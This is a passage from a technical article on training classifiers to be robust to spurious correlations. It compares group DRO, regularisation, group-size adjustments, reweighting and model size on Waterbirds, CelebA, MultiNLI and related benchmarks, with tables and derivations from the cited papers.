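| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

Under standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, although the networks trained with and without it both fitted every training example. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as showing "no improvements". The smallest Waterbirds group has 642 test images, so sampling error in the test set could explain only a few of the 17 points. Networks that fit the training data perfectly can still differ on new images,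 and the group weights may influence which of these networks training reaches. A perfect fit therefore removed all or nearly all of the benefit on CelebA and MultiNLI and reduced it on Waterbirds.

With regularisation, group DRO was well ahead on all three datasets. Early stopping gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the strong penalty on both image datasets, but lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, for example, worst-group accuracy was 1.4 points higher and average accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Early stopping also takes much less compute, since it needs one pass through the data instead of hundreds.

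Several of the early-stopping figures are higher on the test set than on the training set, probably because the training figures are averages over the first pass through the data, when the network is still learning.

### Why regularisation alone can hurt the small group

Average-loss training did worse on the image datasets with regularisation than without it. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

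A regularised network cannot fit every training image, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. The 35.7% in the table means that the network correctly classified 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The other 36 make up nearly a third of its training errors, but they lower its average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. A network trained on average loss can therefore keep the penalty low by misclassifying these images, with little effect on the average. Without the penalty, the network had to fit all 56, and part of what it learned from them carried over to new images.

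Group DRO gives the same errors more weight. With the same penalty, it reached at least 97.5% training accuracy on every group. Its average training accuracy on Waterbirds was even higher than that of average-loss training, at 99.1% against 97.6%. This is probably because the worst group's loss is larger than the average loss, so a penalty of the same size restrains the model less. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the penalty separately for each objective.

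The harm does not occur on every dataset. On MultiNLI, average-loss training reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% with early stopping and 65.7% without it. The shortcut in MultiNLI helps on far fewer examples than the background does in Waterbirds.

A mild penalty does not have these effects. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear models and very wide networks with squared loss that, whatever weights the examples had, the final model stays close to the one unregularised average-loss training would produce unless regularisation noticeably lowers training performance. The standard penalty of 0.0001 is mild in this sense, since ResNet50 still reached 100% training accuracy with it.

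### Weight penalties in language models

The penalty did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 10 and found that worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty, but they do not explain why.

The optimiser may partly explain why the penalty prevents a perfect fit less effectively in BERT than in ResNet50. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50 by gradient descent with momentum, where gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero. A fixed penalty eventually outweighs them and halts the fit before it is perfect. They trained BERT with AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Even tiny gradients from almost fitted examples can therefore produce sizeable steps, so the penalty does less to prevent a perfect fit. A very strong penalty creates a different problem, because it pulls BERT's weights towards zero and away from the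 values learned in pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A more recent result shows that a penalty can help a language model. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine categories as groups. Their variant of group DRO smooths each group's loss over time and raises the weight only of groups that remain hard. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they increased weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights a little at every step, from 0.01 to 0.1. Validation loss fell in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068.

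The range of group losses narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This cut the spread by only a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, though Fodeh and colleagues describe it as roughly halving. The test compared two settings on one model and measured loss rather than accuracy.

In this study, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss from 0.328 to 0.301 compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. But it also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.1 points for choosing the category. A developer who cares about correct labels should therefore choose the penalty by accuracy as well as loss.

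### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap differs between groups. In the penalised Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 1.0 point in the largest group and by 15.4 points in the smallest. Test accuracy in the smallest group was 84.6%, so the network must still have classified all 56 training images in that group correctly.

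Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss. Let $\hat{L}_g$ be the training loss of group g and $\delta_g$ its generalisation gap. The test loss is then $\hat{L}_g + \delta_g$, and the ideal objective would minimise the largest of these sums. The gap is unknown during training, so they estimate it from the group's size, $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{\hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

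The square root appears because, for a fixed model, the mean loss over n random examples typically differs from the expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Training widens the gap because it selects a model that happens to suit those examples, and a more flexible model has more ways to suit them. Standard upper bounds on the gap multiply 1/√n by a measure of the model's flexibility. The constant C, which the developer tunes, takes the place of that measure.

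The table gives the size of the adjustment for the smallest and largest groups in the two image datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Adjustment with C = 2 | Adjustment with C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | 56 | 0.267 | 0.535 |
| | landbird, land | 3,498 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| CelebA | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| | not blond, female | 71,629 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

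Suppose the training loss is 0.05 for waterbirds on land and 0.20 for landbirds on land. Without an adjustment, group DRO gives more weight to the landbirds. With C = 2, the adjusted losses are 0.317 and 0.234, so it gives more weight to the waterbirds. The adjustment is constant for each group, so it does not change the gradient of any group's loss. It affects training only through the group weights, which the algorithm updates using the adjusted losses.

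The adjustment cannot replace regularisation. If the network already fits every example, the adjustment shifts weight to the smallest group, where the gradients are close to zero. It also has no effect on average-loss training, where it would only add a constant to the objective.

Sagawa and colleagues tried values of C from 0 to 5 on top of the strong penalty. On Waterbirds, the best value, 2, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of the errors in that group, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. That gain amounts to two more correct classifications among the 180 test photographs of blond men, so it could easily be chance. A small effect is plausible because CelebA's groups are larger, so with C = 2 the adjustments for the smallest and largest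 groups differ by less than 0.05.

They also report that adjustments helped with early stopping, but they did not study this closely because the group losses have not settled that early in training.

### Reading the curves for each group

A developer can recognise most of these problems by plotting training and validation accuracy for every group after each pass. The table lists the main patterns.

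| Pattern in the curves | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy is near 100% in every group, but validation accuracy is much lower in the small ones | Too little regularisation | A stronger penalty or an earlier stop |
| A small group has low accuracy in both training and validation, while the average is high | The objective gives the group too little weight | Group DRO, or faster updates of the group weights |
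| Training and validation accuracy are close together but low in all groups, including the largest | Too much regularisation | A weaker penalty or longer training |
| Only the smallest groups have a large gap between training and validation accuracy | Different generalisation gaps | A larger C |
| The small groups have higher validation accuracy than the large ones | C is too large | A smaller C |

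Waterbirds shows the last two patterns. With C = 0, the gap for waterbirds on land limited worst-group accuracy. With C = 2, validation accuracy was similar across groups, and with C = 4 the small groups did better than the large ones. This overcorrection occurs because, with C = 4 and zero training loss on the smallest group, the largest group does not become the worst until its loss exceeds 0.47, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of only 0.63. With C = 2, the threshold is a loss of 0.23, or a probability of 0.79.

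These curves are less reliable when a validation group is small. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so at an accuracy of about 87% on that group, the standard error is 2.5 points, more than twice the gain from the group adjustment. Differences of a point or two are too small to justify choosing one setting over another.

Memorisation becomes a severe problem with less data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO on image datasets with eight training examples and two validation examples in each minority group, so validation accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one dataset, where the shortcut was a watermark, average-loss training reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training set but only 1% on the worst group in the test set.

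The study used group DRO to correct networks already trained on average loss. It tried five values of weight decay between 0.01 and 1.0, and 0.1 generally worked best. The study also changed C during training, using a procedure that appears in the code released by Sagawa and colleagues but not in their paper. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9% to 54% on one set of tissue images and from 1% to 43% on the watermark dataset. On a more strongly confounded version of the watermark dataset, where regularisation could not make up for the lack of variety in eight examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 7% to 5%.

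### Learning the settings instead of searching for them

The penalty, learning rate, stopping time and C all interact, and newer methods add further settings. Jo and colleagues take the output of the network's second-to-last layer for each training image and move it a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. They apply the same 1/√n scaling to this distance instead, limiting it to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so in Waterbirds the limit is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

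For small distances, this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to each example's loss:

$$\ell + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\,\|\nabla_z \ell\|$$

Here $\nabla_z \ell$ measures how sharply the loss changes with the representation z. Unlike C/√n, this term depends on the model, so it can penalise fitting a few examples in a way that fails on slightly different ones.

On the original test sets, the method made little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO. The method helped more when the small group differed between training and testing. When Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for group DRO.

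They still had to tune the older settings. For Waterbirds, they searched over three learning rates, three weight penalties, four values of C and eight values of ε. Trying every combination would take 288 training runs of 300 passes each.

To choose ε without seeing the changed test data, they arrange each group's training examples along a line, with similar ones close together, and divide the line into five parts. They hold out the first and last parts in turn and choose the ε with the highest accuracy on the small group. Holding out the ends imitates a change within the group, but it works only if the group has enough examples to spare a fifth of them.

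Bilevel optimisation replaces the search with two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model with given settings, and the outer problem adjusts the settings to reduce the worst group's validation loss. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) applies this to a version of group DRO in which the adversary maximises

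$$\sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_g \left(q_g - \frac{1}{G}\right)^2$$

where G is the number of groups. With η = 0, this is ordinary group DRO. As η grows, the group weights move closer to equal. The inner problem trains only the network's last layer, which keeps it convex, while the outer problem learns η and the earlier layers from the validation data.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) extend this to the perturbation distances of Jo and colleagues in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. They tested it on CelebA, with the same change from no glasses to glasses, and on CivilComments, the collection of online comments. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mentioned Black people never mentioned white people in the training data, but always did in the test data. The table gives mean worst-group accuracies over three runs.

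| Method | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Bilevel, no perturbation | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Bilevel, distance chosen by grid search | 82.5 | 54.7 |
| Bilevel, one learned distance | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Bilevel, a learned distance for each group | 82.8 | 57.4 |

On CelebA, learning the distances beat a grid search by only 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain over group DRO appeared even without any perturbation. One likely reason is that the bilevel methods train most of the network on the validation data, which the other methods use only to compare settings. A developer who trains on the validation data needs another labelled set to check the result. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 87.8% with group DRO to about 79% with the bilevel methods.

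The theory offers some guidance on how strong the penalty should be. For a linear classifier with weight penalty λ, the bound proved by Shen and colleagues on the worst group's test loss contains these terms, apart from constants:

$$\lambda + \eta + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\eta\,n_{\min}}$$

The first two terms reflect the harm from too much regularisation, and the last reflects the harm from too little. If λ and η are equal, the sum is smallest when both equal $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, so the penalty should be weaker when the smallest group is larger. CelebA's smallest group is about 25 times as large as that of Waterbirds, which suggests a penalty about a third as strong. Sagawa and colleagues used one a tenth as strong. The bound omits constants that depend on the problem, so it can show whether to try a stronger or weaker penalty, but not the exact value to use.

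Shen and colleagues report that existing methods perform similarly on the ordinary versions of these benchmarks and that further tuning brings no improvement. If the small groups are unlikely to change after training, a developer therefore has little reason to go beyond a modest search over the penalty, the stopping time and C.

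## Deciding how large a model to use

A developer might use a model with too few weights to memorise rare examples, instead of regularising a large one. This usually lowers average accuracy. Whether it improves worst-group accuracy depends mainly on the training objective, but also on the balance of the data and on pretraining.

### Reweighted models from small to large

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They trained the models with reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, $\hat p_g$:

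$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Giving the four groups in Waterbirds equal total weight makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Unlike the weights in group DRO, these weights don't change during training.

For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed pretrained network, combined the outputs at random into new features, and fitted a logistic regression to these features. The size of this model is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. The table shows errors in per cent.

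| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every example | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit every example | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as models got larger. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training example in those groups correctly.

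Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model on average loss. Worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. A small model therefore helps the worst group only when it is trained with reweighting. A large model trained with reweighting does about as badly on that group as one trained on average loss.

A weight penalty can partly replace shrinking the model. With a penalty of 0.1, large reweighted models had much lower worst-group error than before. A small model was still best on CelebA, but larger models now did better on Waterbirds.

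### Two conditions for the harm

Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points to find out when a larger model lowers worst-group accuracy. Each point has a label and a spurious attribute, both either 1 or −1, and the two match for 90% of the points. Each point also has 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to the attribute plus noise with variance 1.

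The researchers used the same kind of random-feature model as for Waterbirds, again with reweighting. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious features were responsible for the large models' higher error.

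They then varied the majority's share of the data and the amount of noise in the spurious features. Larger models had higher worst-group error only if the majority was large and the spurious features were less noisy than the core ones. With a majority share of 50%, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Average error fell with size in every setting, so a developer who looked only at the average would always choose a large model.

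### Counting the points to memorise

A large model can reach zero training error by relying on either core or spurious features and memorising the training points that those features get wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution needs less memorisation.

A rough count for the synthetic dataset shows why that can favour the shortcut. Averaging the 100 core features reduces the variance of the noise from 100 to 1. The average then has the wrong sign for about 16% of points, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 480 of the 3,000. Averaging the spurious features reduces their variance to 0.01, so their average identifies the attribute almost without error. A model that relies on the attribute has to memorise only the 300 minority points.

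If the groups are balanced, the attribute is wrong for 1,500 points and the core features for about 480, so the preference shifts to the core features. By this count, the shift happens when the minority's share passes 16%. This threshold is approximate because some points need a larger correction than others.

Two studies found signs of such memorisation in trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affect it on majority ones. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for other examples. Both results suggest that networks store minority examples separately, but neither shows that a smaller network would have learned the core features instead.

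### Why the group weights stop mattering

The count explains which solution a large model tends to learn, but not why reweighting, which is meant to give the minority more influence, fails to change it. For logistic regression, this failure has an exact explanation.

The margin of an example is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. For large margins, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss. Training therefore never reaches a minimum, and the weights keep growing, although only their direction affects the predictions.

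Multiplying an example's loss by 62 has the same effect as subtracting 4.1 from its margin, because

$$62\,e^{-\text{margin}} = e^{-(\text{margin}-4.1)}$$

That matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 1,000. As the model's weights grow, the direction approaches the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a weight vector of length 1:

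$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$$

The group weights do not appear in this formula, so reweighted and unweighted logistic regression reach the same classifier if the model can separate the training data. A smaller model that cannot separate the data must misclassify some training examples, and the group weights influence which ones.

### Minimum norm and memorisation

The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

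$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Sagawa and colleagues measure memorisation by how much it increases the squared norm of the model's weights, $\|w\|^2$. In their linear model, each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about σ². Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w then changes the prediction for that example and almost no other. Raising that example's margin by c in this way adds c²/σ² to the squared norm.

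Take σ² = 1 and the 3,000 points from before, with the averages as the two features. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, majority points have margins of about 1, and the 300 minority points have margins of about −1. Each minority point falls short of a margin of 1 by 2, so its squared shortfall is 4 and the total is 1,200. If the model instead puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, half of all points fall short of a margin of 1. The squared shortfall averages 0.5 over the whole dataset, for a total of 1,500.

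The shortcut requires less than the core feature, but the gap is smaller than expected from the counts of 300 points for the shortcut and 480 for the core feature. With balanced groups, the shortcut's requirement rises to 6,000, while the core feature's stays at 1,500.

Two propositions in the paper generalise the comparison. Under the conditions of the main theorem, some classifier that ignores the core feature has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority points. Every separating classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least a multiple of the total number of points. The classifier that ignores the core feature therefore has the smaller norm when the minority is small enough. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features.

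Theorem 1 states that the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. It requires all of the following:

- The minority makes up at most 1 in 2,001 examples but has at least 100 of them, so the dataset has at least 200,100 examples.
- The core feature's noise has a variance of at least 1, so the feature alone misclassifies at least 16% of examples.
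- The spurious feature's noise has a variance of at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. For the smallest dataset allowed, this is about 0.004.
- The noise vectors have an expected squared length of at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, and there are more than some number $N_0$ of noise features. The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$.

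For a small model with no noise features, reweighting gives a worst-group error below 1/4. This half of the theorem applies with unlimited data, a minority share of exactly 1 in 2,001, a core variance of exactly 1 and no noise in the spurious feature.

These conditions are extreme. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images have a mismatched background, about 100 times the largest minority share that the theorem allows. The theorem proves that model size can do serious harm, but it does not establish whether this will happen on a particular dataset. The evidence for milder cases comes from the simulations and the two image datasets.

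The explanation also assumes that the shortcut is the less noisy feature. Sagawa and colleagues note that a core feature might instead be accurate but complicated, and that training might avoid it because it is complicated. For ordinary linear regression, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that when the signal is strong compared with the noise, larger models are less accurate on the minority.

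### Reweighting in neural networks

Experiments found the same loss of effect in neural networks before there was a theory for it. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to the fraction of images that the networks classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points.

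The effect of class weights can take a long time to disappear. BERT needed more than 100 passes through a set of sentence pairs before its predictions settled, although developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. A penalty on the model's weights preserved some of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest this is because the penalty, unlike dropout, stops the model's weights from growing without limit, which fits the max-margin argument.

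Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of these observations for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In 2022, Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to methods that change the weights during training, including group DRO and most other forms of DRO. They call the whole class generalised reweighting.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the labels are 1 and −1, and the model's weights start at zero. Every gradient step is a combination of the two inputs, so the third weight stays at zero. A perfect fit requires the first two weights to be 1 and −1, however much each example counts in the loss. In general, if there are more features than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, gradient descent can reach only one perfect fit from a given starting point,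 so changing the example weights changes the path to that fit but not the fit itself.

Zhai and colleagues showed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO all produced the same 784 weights.

For very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, there is a proven upper bound on the difference in predictions between generalised reweighting and average-loss training. The bound shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the width, so reducing it to a tenth requires a network 10,000 times as wide. The proof assumes that each example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR and chi-square DRO give no weight to examples whose losses fall below their thresholds, so the result does not automatically cover them. For logistic loss without a penalty, the equivalence between the two training methods covers only linear models.

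The theory also assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model. Ordinary networks can behave differently. On Waterbirds, for example, group DRO helped a ResNet50 that fit the training data perfectly. The equivalence is therefore a good reason to distrust reweighting once training error reaches zero, but it does not prove that reweighting has no effect on a particular network.

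To avoid this problem, Zhai and colleagues suggest using a loss that requires larger margins for smaller groups, or one that falls more slowly than the logistic loss, for example in proportion to 1/margin. Multiplying a 1/margin loss by 62 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 62, which is a large change however big the margin is. A developer can also add training data or start from a better point, such as a pretrained network.

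### Larger models trained on average loss

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models generally did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks, and trained all of them on average loss without group labels.

Larger pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on the CelebA tasks, even with pretraining, and models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

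These results need not conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because the objectives differ. Reweighting gives small models an advantage that disappears as models become large enough to fit every example, whereas average loss gives them no such advantage. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with average loss, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed near 50%, much like the flat curve that Sagawa and colleagues had found for the same objective.

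Pham and colleagues generally trained their models until average training accuracy was at or near 100%, so most of their experiments compare large models with even larger ones. But the harm under reweighting appears when a model first becomes large enough to fit all the training data.

They advise using a larger pretrained model when group labels are unavailable. When labels are available, they recommend group DRO, which generally did better on the worst group than average-loss training and also works on large networks with enough regularisation.

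### Class balance during fine-tuning

A developer without group labels can still balance the classes, since every training example has a class label. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues examined how class balancing affects the benefit of a larger model in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). They fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights, and trained them long enough to reveal any overfitting.

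With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, larger models did no better or did worse. The largest declines were on CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

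The unsuitable methods included weighting the rarer class more heavily and sampling it more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, both raised worst-group accuracy early in training and then lost the gain, as the equivalence results would suggest. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the small group within the rarer class, such as blond men among blond people in CelebA.

When the experiments of Pham and colleagues were repeated with balanced classes, increasing ResNet size helped much more clearly on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. A newer type of image network did improve with size on CelebA, so the effect of size depends on the architecture as well as the data.

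LaBonte and colleagues describe the earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues as average-loss training on unbalanced classes, but those experiments found that increasing model size was harmful under reweighting by group. The results from LaBonte and colleagues therefore do not overturn the earlier finding. They show that balancing and size can work together in pretrained models if the balancing method keeps its effect until the end of training.

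### A hidden penalty in wide models

Even if larger models trained on average loss do not get worse, they still rely on shortcuts, with or without a weight penalty. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) offers an explanation for models with squared loss.

One way to measure a model's reliance on a shortcut is to replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as by putting a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. If the model's output still varies with the original label, "boat", it must be using the background. This test does not measure worst-group accuracy.

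In their theory, the label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, so the background adds no information about the label once the core features are known. With more examples than features, linear regression without a penalty therefore does not rely on the background on average. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes it rely on the background somewhat, because spreading the weight over correlated core and background features reduces the penalty.

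Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random-feature model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\cdot\frac{D}{n} + \frac{D}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

Here D is the number of input features, n the number of examples, p the number of random features and λ the penalty the developer chose. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function the model applies to its random features.

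The first term remains even when λ is zero. In an experiment with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, this term was about 0.05 for a common non-linear function, and the model relied on the shortcut. For an almost linear function, the term was about 0.005, and the reliance nearly disappeared.

The first term does not depend on p. Once a model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, widening it further changes little, which fits the flat worst-group curves under average-loss training. More examples would reduce the hidden penalty.

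Bombari and Mondelli show that, in linear regression with plenty of data, adding a small penalty lowers the ordinary test loss but increases reliance on the shortcut. A developer who chooses the penalty by average loss will therefore tend to accept some reliance.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) studies a similar model with a penalty and derives a separate test error for each of two groups. These errors depend on the ratio of parameters to examples, so a model size that suits one group may not suit the other.

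### Large pretrained models used as they are

The newest evidence covers much larger models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models trained on pairs of images and captions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without further training, each model assigned an image to the class whose text description matched it best, so the tests used no group weights or class balancing.

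They compared accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is an artificial dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The other rows compare models of different sizes with the same training data, model family, image resolution and patch size.

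| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change in accuracy with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model was better | 25 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

The matched comparisons are more informative than the correlations because large models often also have better training data. On CelebA, the positive correlation with size disappeared when the training data were the same.

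The fall of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is less certain than it looks, because the 26 comparisons overlap and come from only 11 sets of models. The results were also erratic. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. In another, it fell from 76.8% to 31.2% with one increase in size. These results support the claim that using a larger model is an unreliable way to improve worst-group accuracy, but they don't establish that larger models are generally worse.

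The pattern is clearer within UrbanCars. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with model size when both shortcuts pointed to the correct class, but only 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong class. Its correlation with training set size was almost the same in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Larger models therefore seem to make better use of context, which helps only when the context points to the correct class.

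Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars to careful selection of the training data. That figure comes from comparing models trained on one curated dataset, which averaged 78.7%, with models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, which averaged 54.1%. The two sets of models may differ in other ways. But in the same study, models trained on a filtered dataset of about a billion images averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as models trained on an unfiltered dataset of that size. On CelebA, the models trained on the filtered dataset did much better, at 81.1% against 52.7%.

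The results also depend somewhat on the wording of the class descriptions. With a larger set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still well below the 0.49 correlation between training set size and worst-group accuracy.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among such models. Two of them had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Only six of the 194 were in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, and one of them was the smallest size in its family. A developer choosing a pretrained model therefore needs to measure the worst-group accuracy of each candidate, including the smaller ones, on the intended task.

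## Balancing the data or guessing the groups instead

Group DRO adjusts its group weights throughout training. A developer with the same group labels can instead fix the weights in advance, or discard examples until all groups are the same size. On several datasets these simpler methods work about as well. A developer with fewer group labels can retrain only the last layer of a network, or guess which training examples come from groups on which the model does poorly.

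### When fixed weights can match group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the loss is continuous and convex, and the uncertainty set and the set of possible models are convex, closed and bounded, then the uncertainty set contains a distribution on which the DRO solution has the lowest expected loss. In group DRO, that distribution is a mixture of groups, so if its proportions are used as fixed training weights, the DRO solution is one of the models that minimise the weighted loss.

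The weights that minimise worst-group loss need not be equal. In the toy problem with groups at −1 and 1, suppose noise adds 0.5 to the second group's loss at every θ. Equal weights still give θ = 0, with a worst-group loss of 1.5. DRO moves θ to 0.125, where both groups have a loss of about 1.27. Fixed weights reach that point only if the noisier group's weight is 0.5625, and finding this number means solving the DRO problem first.

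Even the right weights may not single out the DRO solution. In median estimation with equal weights, the DRO solution, θ = 0, is a minimiser, but so is θ = 1, which suits only one group.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights that produce the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common data points and a single parameter. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Two other parameter values each give one point a low loss and the other a loss of 1.0, and every fixed weighting leads to one of these two values.

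For example, suppose both points have a loss of 0.6 at the DRO solution, while at the value that suits one point, that point has a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of at most 1. The weighted loss at the DRO solution is 0.6 whatever the weights. At the value that suits the more heavily weighted point, it is at most 0.5, because the other point has no more than half the weight. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so only experiments can show whether reweighting is good enough for them.

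### Reweighting against group DRO

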